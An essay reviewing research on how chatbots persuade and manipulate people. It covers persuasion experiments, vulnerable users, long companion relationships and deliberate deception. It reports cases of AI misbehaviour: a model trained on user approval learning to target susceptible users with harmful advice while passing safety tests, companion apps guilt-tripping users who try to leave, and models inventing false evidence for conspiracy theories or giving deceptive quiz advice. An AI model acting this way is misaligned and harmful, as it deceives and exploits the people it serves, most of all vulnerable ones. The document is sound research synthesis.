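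Trust in AI may matter more. The causal forest for Canada ranked it first, although people who trust AI could be more persuadable for some other reason. Experiments that make people warier avoid this problem. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested brief warnings on 3,208 people and found the warnings offered some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people were less persuaded if they thought the chatbot was politically biased.

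But people's trust in an AI can change with feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. So people who are good at spotting a bad adviser may be no safer on political questions, where nobody tells them the correct answer.

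In the same experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard about problems, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were best at resisting persuasion. Education, a separate trait, made no clear difference in the GPT-4 debates. There is less evidence on political knowledge. The British team told some of its models how much each person knew about politics, along with their age, education and party, but this personalisation added very little to the persuasive effect. This is indirect evidence that similar arguments work on most people, but not that they work equally well.

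### Groups that move in parallel

These mostly modest differences fit older research on political persuasion. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) used randomised experiments to argue that people on opposing sides respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. The two sides still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. His conclusion contradicts a popular theory of motivated reasoning, which predicts that people who see evidence against their views will often hold those views more strongly.

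In one of Coppock's examples, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, Republicans moved 1.13 points towards the proposal and Democrats moved 0.54. Among a separate group of policy professionals, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock calls these differences mild, but in the first group Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, which is unlikely to be chance. Ten days later, Republicans in that group had kept 80% of the effect and Democrats 58%, so the Republicans' remaining shift was nearly three times as large.

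Coppock accepts that effects are not exactly equal but argues that they rarely point in opposite directions, and in the finished book concludes that such backlash is rare to nonexistent. A possible exception involving AI comes from Poland, where supporters of Karol Nawrocki moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after a pro-Nawrocki chatbot argued without using facts. However, this compares the same people before and after the conversation, so regression to the mean could explain it. Lin and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a drop in stated likelihood of voting among people who had started at 100%.

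Coppock excludes messages about which groups support a policy from the rule, because these can move people's opinions in opposite directions. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. A chatbot that mentions endorsements could have the same effect.

The rule describes the averages of large groups. Republicans and Democrats could each move by 1 point on average because one person in a hundred in each party moved by 100 points. If loneliness or illness makes people susceptible, and these are about equally common in both parties, comparing the parties would not reveal that susceptibility. Coppock's results are therefore good evidence that neither side of politics is immune to persuasion, but they do little to rule out a strongly affected minority.

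### People whom paid panels miss

The people most likely to be strongly affected may never take part in a persuasion experiment. The large British study recruited adults through Prolific, so it had no participants under 18. If the Polish result on age is right, younger adults are easier to persuade than older ones, but extending that trend to children would be a guess.

Participants in the British study also had to pass a short writing test. Other studies remove people who fail attention checks or answer too quickly. These rules improve the data but tend to exclude people who are confused or distressed. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for paid surveys, and researchers would have good ethical reasons not to try to change that person's mind.

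Some heavy users of chatbots probably take part in these studies, since people on survey sites spend a lot of time online. But a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot can't measure the influence of an assistant they talk to for hours every day, or of a companion chatbot they have used for a year.

Even a sample that matched the public perfectly would contain too few people with a rare vulnerability to noticeably change the average. Suppose 7 people in 10,000 are vulnerable. An experiment with 40,000 participants would include about 28 of them, and the American election experiment, with 2,306, would include one or two. If all 28 moved by 50 points more than everyone else, the average effect would rise by less than 0.04 points. Researchers who didn't already know what to look for would almost certainly miss the effect on them.

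### Rare harm among hundreds of millions of users

Companies that run chatbots can look for rare problems in a much larger population. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of each of three serious problems. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the company had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Multiplying each share by that total gives an estimate of how many people showed those signs.

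| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added, because some people appear in more than one. The figures are also rough, because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose that 5 users in 10,000 have signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches four of them and wrongly flags three others would give a rate of 7 in 10,000, the same as OpenAI's 0.07%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods and its users change.

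These figures measure how common the signs are, not how often ChatGPT causes them. Some people develop psychosis or consider suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and someone in distress may turn to one for help. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that a family has accused ChatGPT of guiding their teenager to suicide. Such a case can raise a serious question about what a chatbot did, but it can't be used to estimate how many other people have been harmed.

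To measure the chatbot's contribution, a company could randomly give some users a new version and others the old one, then count how many in each group showed signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the new version raised the weekly share of users showing these signs from 0.070% to 0.077%. Across 800 million users, that would be 56,000 more people a week. A trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No university could run a trial of that size, but a large AI company could, if it found an ethical way.

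Changes in the chatbot's behaviour are easier to measure than changes in its users. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. However, the clinicians who helped judge such responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Better responses also do not prove that users had better outcomes.

The total-change formula used for elections doesn't suit this kind of harm. In an election, a voter who moves left can cancel out one who moves right, so the net change matters most. If a chatbot helps one person through a crisis and makes another person's crisis worse, the average effect may be zero, but the second person has still been harmed. To judge the risk, researchers need to count the people harmed and the people helped separately.

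### How a model can learn to single people out

A chatbot could also come to treat susceptible people differently without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, freely available model, to earn the equivalent of a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation.

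In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Some simulated users rewarded it for encouraging these impulses, while others preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the first group from descriptions of their personality and encouraged their harmful plans, even when they made up only 2% of users. It continued to behave well towards nearly everyone else.

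A simple example shows why training can produce this result. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of good advice and 10% approve of harmful advice, while for the 2% of users who are susceptible, these figures are reversed. A model that always gives good advice gets approval 88.4% of the time, while one that gives harmful advice only to the susceptible users gets it 90% of the time. The developer would see a small rise in satisfaction and couldn't tell from the average that some users were getting harmful advice.

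Standard safety tests might also miss this manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than before on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

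The experiment shows that training for approval can produce targeting, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers had another AI system add hints to the descriptions of susceptible users, suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Chatbots rarely get such clear hints about real people, although a long chat history might reveal much the same thing. The users' ratings were also simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated ratings would not be realistic for most people.

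Later events support part of the concern. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The flattery affected users in general, so it isn't evidence that the model had learned to target a minority. Jones and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, so a model that learns to flatter for approval may also become more persuasive, though this finding is a correlation.

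Developers can look for targeting by testing a model on simulated users who seem lonely, dependent or unwell, and comparing its answers with those it gives other users. OpenAI's 2025 tests used deliberately difficult conversations like these, and the company said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Random samples of ordinary conversations are much less useful. If 7 users in 10,000 are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads conversations from 1,000 randomly chosen users has about a 50% chance of missing them all.

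## Long relationships with chatbots

In nearly all the persuasion experiments described so far, participants talked to a chatbot they had never used before. Outside the laboratory, many people return to the same chatbot for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. About 4% did so every day. Most of these people used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and far fewer used companion apps.

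### Why a relationship might make a chatbot more persuasive

People commonly give four reasons to expect a larger effect from a familiar chatbot, all of them hypotheses. One is trust. Someone who has had a year of good advice about recipes, contracts and a sick child may accept the same assistant's claim about a tax without checking it. Another is disclosure, because a person who confides in a chatbot gives it information it can use to choose arguments. Personal profiles added little to the effect in the large British study, but they contained nothing so intimate.

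Dependence might matter too, because a person who would be upset to lose a companion may avoid disagreeing with it. Finally, someone who takes their questions to a chatbot instead of to friends may hear fewer objections to what it tells them. In the formula for total change, hearing fewer objections would reduce c, the share of the change that opposing arguments undo. The other three factors would mainly increase d, the effect per conversation.

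Each hypothesis has two parts: long use produces trust, disclosure, dependence or isolation, and this makes people easier to persuade. Researchers have tested the first part in several long studies but have hardly tested the second.

### The long studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from the same people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

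Kirk and colleagues varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship. They applied a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths. At one end the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

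Two more trials were about personal advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Tailored to you*, gave some chatbots summaries of earlier conversations, gave others a profile from a survey, and gave the rest no personal information. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a chatbot that affirmed whatever users thought with a neutral one, one that challenged them, and no chatbot.

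The longest study was observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented friends, mentors and romantic partners, and surveyed them again about a year later.

| Study | Length | People at the start | People at the end | What the researchers randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | 28 days | 2,539 enrolled | 981 analysed | Text or voice; topic |
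| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, every weekday | 2,028 | 1,820 | Relationship-seeking; topic; memory |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 1,107 finished the first session | 992 analysed | Use of personal information |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 sessions | 1,400 | 84% of chatbot users, 90% of the rest | Type of chatbot, or none |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | Nothing |

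The OpenAI and MIT trial analysed only 39% of the people who enrolled. It excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks, so its results describe people who were willing to keep talking to a chatbot. All four trials also paid participants to hold the conversations, so they have the same limitation as the persuasion experiments, forced exposure. A relationship formed through paid, scheduled conversations may be weaker than one that someone seeks out because they are lonely.

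### Trust and closeness

A chatbot's manner can change how people see it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 10.3 points higher on a 100-point scale of feeling understood than people with a relationship-avoiding one. They also placed their chatbot 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better understood by the affirming chatbot than by the neutral one, and that the difference grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory between sessions.

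The studies conflict on whether people grow closer to a chatbot just by using it for longer. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, closeness rose steadily over five days in every group. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the feeling of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Both trials that found growing closeness had people discuss personal problems, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated politics, which may explain part of the difference. Kirk and colleagues also used an older model.

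Feeling close to a chatbot is different from believing what it says. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which neither a chatbot's warmth nor how much it tailored answers to the user's context had a significant effect on trust. People who used AI often trusted the chatbot more, but they may use AI often because they already trust it. The direction of causation is also unclear in Fang and colleagues' finding that people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it after four weeks.

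The result closest to persuasion is Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people with the affirming chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the neutral one. But an affirming chatbot mostly encourages people to do what they already wanted, so the result doesn't show that it could talk them into something else. Prior trust in AI advice made no detectable difference to the trial's main results, whereas in Lin and colleagues' Canadian election experiment, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade.

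### What people tell a chatbot

People disclose more as conversations continue. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants rated their conversations as deeper and more intimate each day, whether or not the chatbot had any personal information. The researchers also counted personal details in the messages and found an average of 3.34 for people whose chatbot had memory and 3.04 for those whose chatbot had none. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the count rose faster over the week in the memory group.

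The subject of the conversation had a clearer effect. Kirk and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot. Those assigned to emotional topics scored 4.2 points higher than those assigned to political ones after one week, and 9.3 points higher after four weeks. Comfort was fairly high across groups, averaging 68 out of 100.

It is much less clear that personal information helps a chatbot influence anyone. After the first session, people in both of Akbulut and colleagues' personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the ordinary group, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot puts people off if it seems to know too much too soon. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise may have caused the difference,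 and they may have affected the other personalised group too. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest where the chatbot had a survey profile.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the week, people suggested unusual uses for a household object with help from the AI, and believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted no more of the AI's impossible suggestions than the others did. They accepted about 0.5 more of its plausible suggestions on average, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

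Memory had few effects in Kirk and colleagues' trial either, although people noticed it. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, a relationship-seeking manner made it seem 13 points more personalised. A chatbot that sounds as if it knows someone may therefore get some of the benefit of actually knowing them.

### Dependence

Kirk and colleagues found that people could become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet each week, people with relationship-seeking chatbots felt sadder that their conversations had ended than people with relationship-avoiding ones did. This difference averaged 6 points and widened over the month.

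The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. After all the paid tasks, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to their AI. The fee was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% did so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study where people had talked to the chatbot only once, though people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Within the longer study, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking chatbots than to relationship-avoiding ones.

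About 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about stopping, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the chatbot also discussed emotional topics, it was one more person for every 11. But the method used only the direction of each person's trend, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough to count. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

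In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of AISI describes what appear to be Kirk and colleagues' results as addiction-like. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that people with a severe dependency continue despite harm, and they found no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health.

Attachment was strongest at a setting of 0.5, on a scale where 0 was the model's ordinary behaviour and 1 was the most relationship-seeking version. At 1, the chatbot put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

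Fang and colleagues' trial is harder to interpret. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, but the trial didn't randomly assign how long they used it, and loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day. The trial did randomly assign people to text or voice, and it found less dependence among voice users after adjusting for time spent. But the voice groups spent more time with the chatbot, and adjusting for something the assignment changed can reintroduce the bias that randomisation removes.

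The two trials also had different results for personal conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The trials used different comparison groups and questions, so both results could be right.

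### Fewer competing voices

A month with a chatbot can change whom people want to confide in. During the OpenAI and MIT trial, the share of participants who said they would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Shi and colleagues found that the change depended on the assigned topic.

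| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups already differed before the conversations began, at 31.6% and 20.2%. If they were about the same size, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The many exclusions may have left different kinds of people in each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

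Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments support the same conclusion and don't have this weakness. People spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human. But people might have answered differently if the alternative had been a close friend rather than a stranger.

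Ibrahim and colleagues found that people still preferred friends and family to the chatbot as a source of advice, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the affirming group than in the neutral group. The affirming group was also a little less satisfied with its social life (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though it did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had just discussed a problem with the affirming chatbot felt less need to talk about it further. An assistant could therefore lead someone to hear fewer second opinions on a particular decision without making them more isolated.

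Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users over a year and found that heavier users spent less time with people in person, and that those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The links were weak. A difference of one standard deviation in how intensively people used chatbots was associated, through time spent with people, with a difference of about 0.02 in well-being. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. For example, someone may turn to a chatbot because their friends have moved away. Only 37% of the original group answered the second survey, and a quarter of those had stopped using Character.AI.

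Whom people turn to for comfort is also weak evidence of where they get their political views. A person who tells only a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister may still hear about taxes from colleagues, family and television.

### Apps that try to stop people leaving

The most direct evidence that companion chatbots influence behaviour concerns what happens when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI. GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said it was leaving. The chatbots responded to 37% of 1,200 such farewells with an emotional tactic. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a selfie that the user would miss, and some described holding the user back.

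De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactic fits Simon's definition of manipulation well because it gives people no reason to stay and works by exploiting an emotional reaction.

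Few people write much after a polite goodbye, so even a short extra exchange produces a large ratio, like the factor of 14. The tactics also made people feel manipulated, and more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others. Needy or coercive messages provoked the worst reactions.

The participants had no long history with these chatbots, so the experiments show that an emotional appeal can work without a relationship, but not that it works better with one. The tactic may still reach attached users most often. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of real conversations overall, but in more than half of the longest ones. An app that keeps people talking also gets more chances to persuade them of other things.

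### What the trials leave out

The long trials measured closeness, reliance, loneliness and well-being. None of their published results show whether a chatbot that people have come to trust can change their political beliefs or persuade them to do something that takes money or effort. The persuasion experiments measure beliefs and sometimes actions, but they use an unfamiliar chatbot. Carrillo and colleagues' study, with four weekly conversations and 770 Italians, comes closest to combining repeated contact with a test of persuasion. But everyone in it had the same amount of contact, so it can't show how much familiarity adds to a chatbot's influence.

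Kirk and colleagues have collected some of the missing data. Every week, their participants discussed a moral dilemma and giving part of a £5 bonus to charity with the chatbot. In the political half of the trial, the chatbot argued for a policy each day, and about 1,000 people rated their support before and after. The researchers are keeping the results on influence for a separate paper.

If those results show that relationship-seeking chatbots moved people further, and that their advantage grew over the month, they would be the first good evidence that a relationship increases persuasion. If the two kinds of chatbot did equally well, the hypothesis would look much weaker, at least for relationships that last a few weeks. However, a decision about a few pounds is not a costly one. People also chose political topics from a list, so their views on the topics they discussed in the fourth week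 may have been easier or harder to shift than their views on those from the first.

### Familiarity may teach people to discount a chatbot

A long relationship could also make a chatbot less persuasive. Regular users see it make mistakes, repeat itself and agree with everything. Jones and colleagues' experiments with feedback suggest that people learn from such experience. Users may also tire of a chatbot's charm, since the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots faded over time.

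Knowing that the other party is a machine, as people who use an assistant every day do, may limit closeness from the start. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in text conversations designed to turn strangers into friends. In emotional conversations, AI created more closeness than humans did, but only if the researchers had labelled it as human.

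*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that brief warnings helped protect people. This is some indirect evidence that experience with chatbots could protect them too, since a user who notices that an assistant keeps recommending one company's products might become just as wary without a warning.

This argument depends on people finding out when a chatbot is wrong. Suppose someone asks an assistant 1,000 questions a year whose answers they can check, such as whether a recipe works, and 980 of the answers are right. The assistant also gives slanted answers to five political questions. The user has learned, correctly, that it is 98% reliable on questions they can check, but they can't tell from this that the five political answers are slanted. Familiarity should therefore protect people much better against assistants that are often and visibly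 wrong than against ones that are nearly always right.

In Kalla's political experiment, prior ordinary use of a chatbot did not obviously change how people responded. People who used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one open conversation moved by 21 percentage points, close to the 20 points that newer chatbots produced among first-time users in Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. The policies and samples differed, so this comparison can't rule out a moderate effect of prior use in either direction.

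### An experiment that could test the hypothesis

A direct test could begin like Kirk and colleagues' trial, with adults talking to an assistant every weekday for four weeks about ordinary matters. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four final conversations:

- Their own assistant tries to persuade them of something.
- An unfamiliar assistant, running on the same model, makes the same attempt.
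- An unfamiliar assistant makes the attempt with a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- Their own assistant talks about something neutral.

If people's own assistant persuaded them more than the unfamiliar one without a summary did, the relationship would have increased the effect. If the unfamiliar assistant with a summary was as persuasive as their own, the advantage would come from what people had disclosed. If the summary didn't make the unfamiliar assistant more persuasive, trust or attachment would be a likelier cause. If people's own assistant persuaded them least, they would have learned to discount it as they became familiar with it.

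The outcome should include a decision to give up money or effort, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that led people to act most. Participants could earn a £20 bonus and decide how much of it to give to a charity. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a dull clicking task that raised money, which measures effort instead of money given. A second survey a few months later would show whether the effect lasted, which is worth checking because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found no lasting effect on donations.

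Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 20 scale points and familiarity adds 2.5 points to the effect. Each group would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If about 10% dropped out, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the researchers would need to start with roughly 4,500. At that trial's rate of £12 an hour, twenty 15-minute sessions would cost £60 a person, or £270,000 in total. This is a lot for a university but very little for an AI company or a government institute.

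To make the experiment ethical, the researchers would have the assistant use only accurate claims and argue for harmless choices, such as a gift to a well-run charity. Participants would agree in advance that some conversations might be designed to change their minds. This could put them on guard, but equally in every group. The researchers would screen out people in crisis, provide a button for reporting harm, as Kirk and colleagues did, and explain everything at the end. Participants could then take back their donation.

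Four weeks of paid conversation can't reproduce an attachment that has lasted a year. A companion app could study such attachments in existing users who agree to take part. It could randomly assign each user to get a reminder to book an overdue blood-pressure check from either their own companion or an unfamiliar assistant, then count the appointments. Users would benefit if the persuasion worked. But people may follow a companion's advice more readily when it is good for them, so a large effect on health checks would not prove that the companion could also persuade them to take out a bad loan.

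## Deception and false claims

An ethical experiment on long relationships would limit the assistant to accurate claims, but a fraudster or propagandist would not. A chatbot that is free to lie can use any argument, including ones without evidence. This should help it most when the facts favour the other side, although people may stop listening if they notice the lies. A chatbot can also deceive without stating anything false, by choosing true statements that mislead, hiding its aim or posing as a person.

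### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage. In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking program judged about 91% of the theories false.

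In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as persuasive in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, and it almost never refused to promote a theory. In both experiments, chance could explain the difference between the rise and the fall. But very large changes toward the truth were more common than very large changes away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

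People also preferred the chatbot that promoted the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and thought it no more biased than the chatbot that argued against the theory. This may be partly because they had picked a theory they found half-credible, so the chatbot promoting it was agreeing with them.

In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Clearly false claims fell from 22.8% of those it made in favour of conspiracy theories to 5.9%, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. So freedom to lie did make the chatbot more persuasive, but only on the side that lacked good evidence. (The researchers recruited people for each experiment separately, so this comparison is a little less secure than a randomised one.)

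Part of the drop came from the model not promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often arguing against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect. It could do this by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, so someone checking each claim separately would find nothing wrong. For instance, it could mention that governments have run secret medical experiments to suggest that a new vaccine is one of them, even though the past experiments are no evidence of that.

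For the fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Claims that were false | Change in belief (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

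GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, so belief in it fell. Of the three models that followed their instructions, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no evidence here that lying as often as possible makes a persuader more effective.

People were more careful about what they would write in public. The share who said they would publish a post supporting a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it and rose by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, after they heard the case for it. These were mock posts and stated intentions. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs that a chatbot plants will spread from person to person less than its effect on private belief suggests.

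Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot had misled them, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to well below its level before the first conversation. But this correction came within minutes and with an open admission of deception, while a real victim might wait months for a correction or never get one.

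### Why invented facts can work

The same line of research suggests why a chatbot can promote a false theory so easily. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked to a chatbot that argued against it. The standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points, while one told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, or telling the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's beliefs kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

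The version without facts also told more stories and appealed more to empathy, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of removing facts. Still, its result matches the large British study's finding that factual argument persuades best. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues argue that people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, so a claim only has to look factual to have this effect.

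In the British study, the most persuasive models were often less accurate. Instructing models to support their arguments with facts also made some of them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. A likely reason is that models run out of accurate facts when they have to produce many in a few minutes.

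This link between persuasion and inaccuracy doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people. In the conspiracy experiments, the instruction to be accurate hardly weakened the case against the theories. False claims may therefore be a by-product of making many claims, at least when a persuader has plenty of true ones.

### Quiz advice with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception in a quiz that paid people a bonus for correct answers. The quiz had ten questions with two options each. Some people took it alone, while others exchanged messages with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

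| Adviser | Correct answers | Change from working alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude helped more than the humans when it was honest and did more damage when it lied. Its honest advice removed about 41% of the errors people would have made alone, while its deceptive advice spoiled about 22% of their correct answers. Honest advice therefore had the larger proportional effect. Deception changed overall accuracy slightly more, but people who get 70% right on their own have more room to fall than to rise. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a different mix of questions, honest advice removed about 34% of errors and deceptive advice spoiled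 about 23% of correct answers.

Claude's influence also declined during the quiz. At first, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but this gap shrank by about 1 point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people stayed confident in the right answer despite one of its false arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%.

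A chatbot that lies often may therefore lose its influence quickly. But about half the advice in this quiz was false, and Liu and colleagues had told people that the chatbot might not be helpful. Quiz takers were probably more likely to catch its lies than users of a mostly reliable assistant would be.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

A model's attempts to manipulate people can also fail, so Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often those attempts occur separately from whether people change their minds. The paper reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. The supplements and investment funds were fictitious.

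Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as steering someone towards a risky fund. For one group, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured the same choice.

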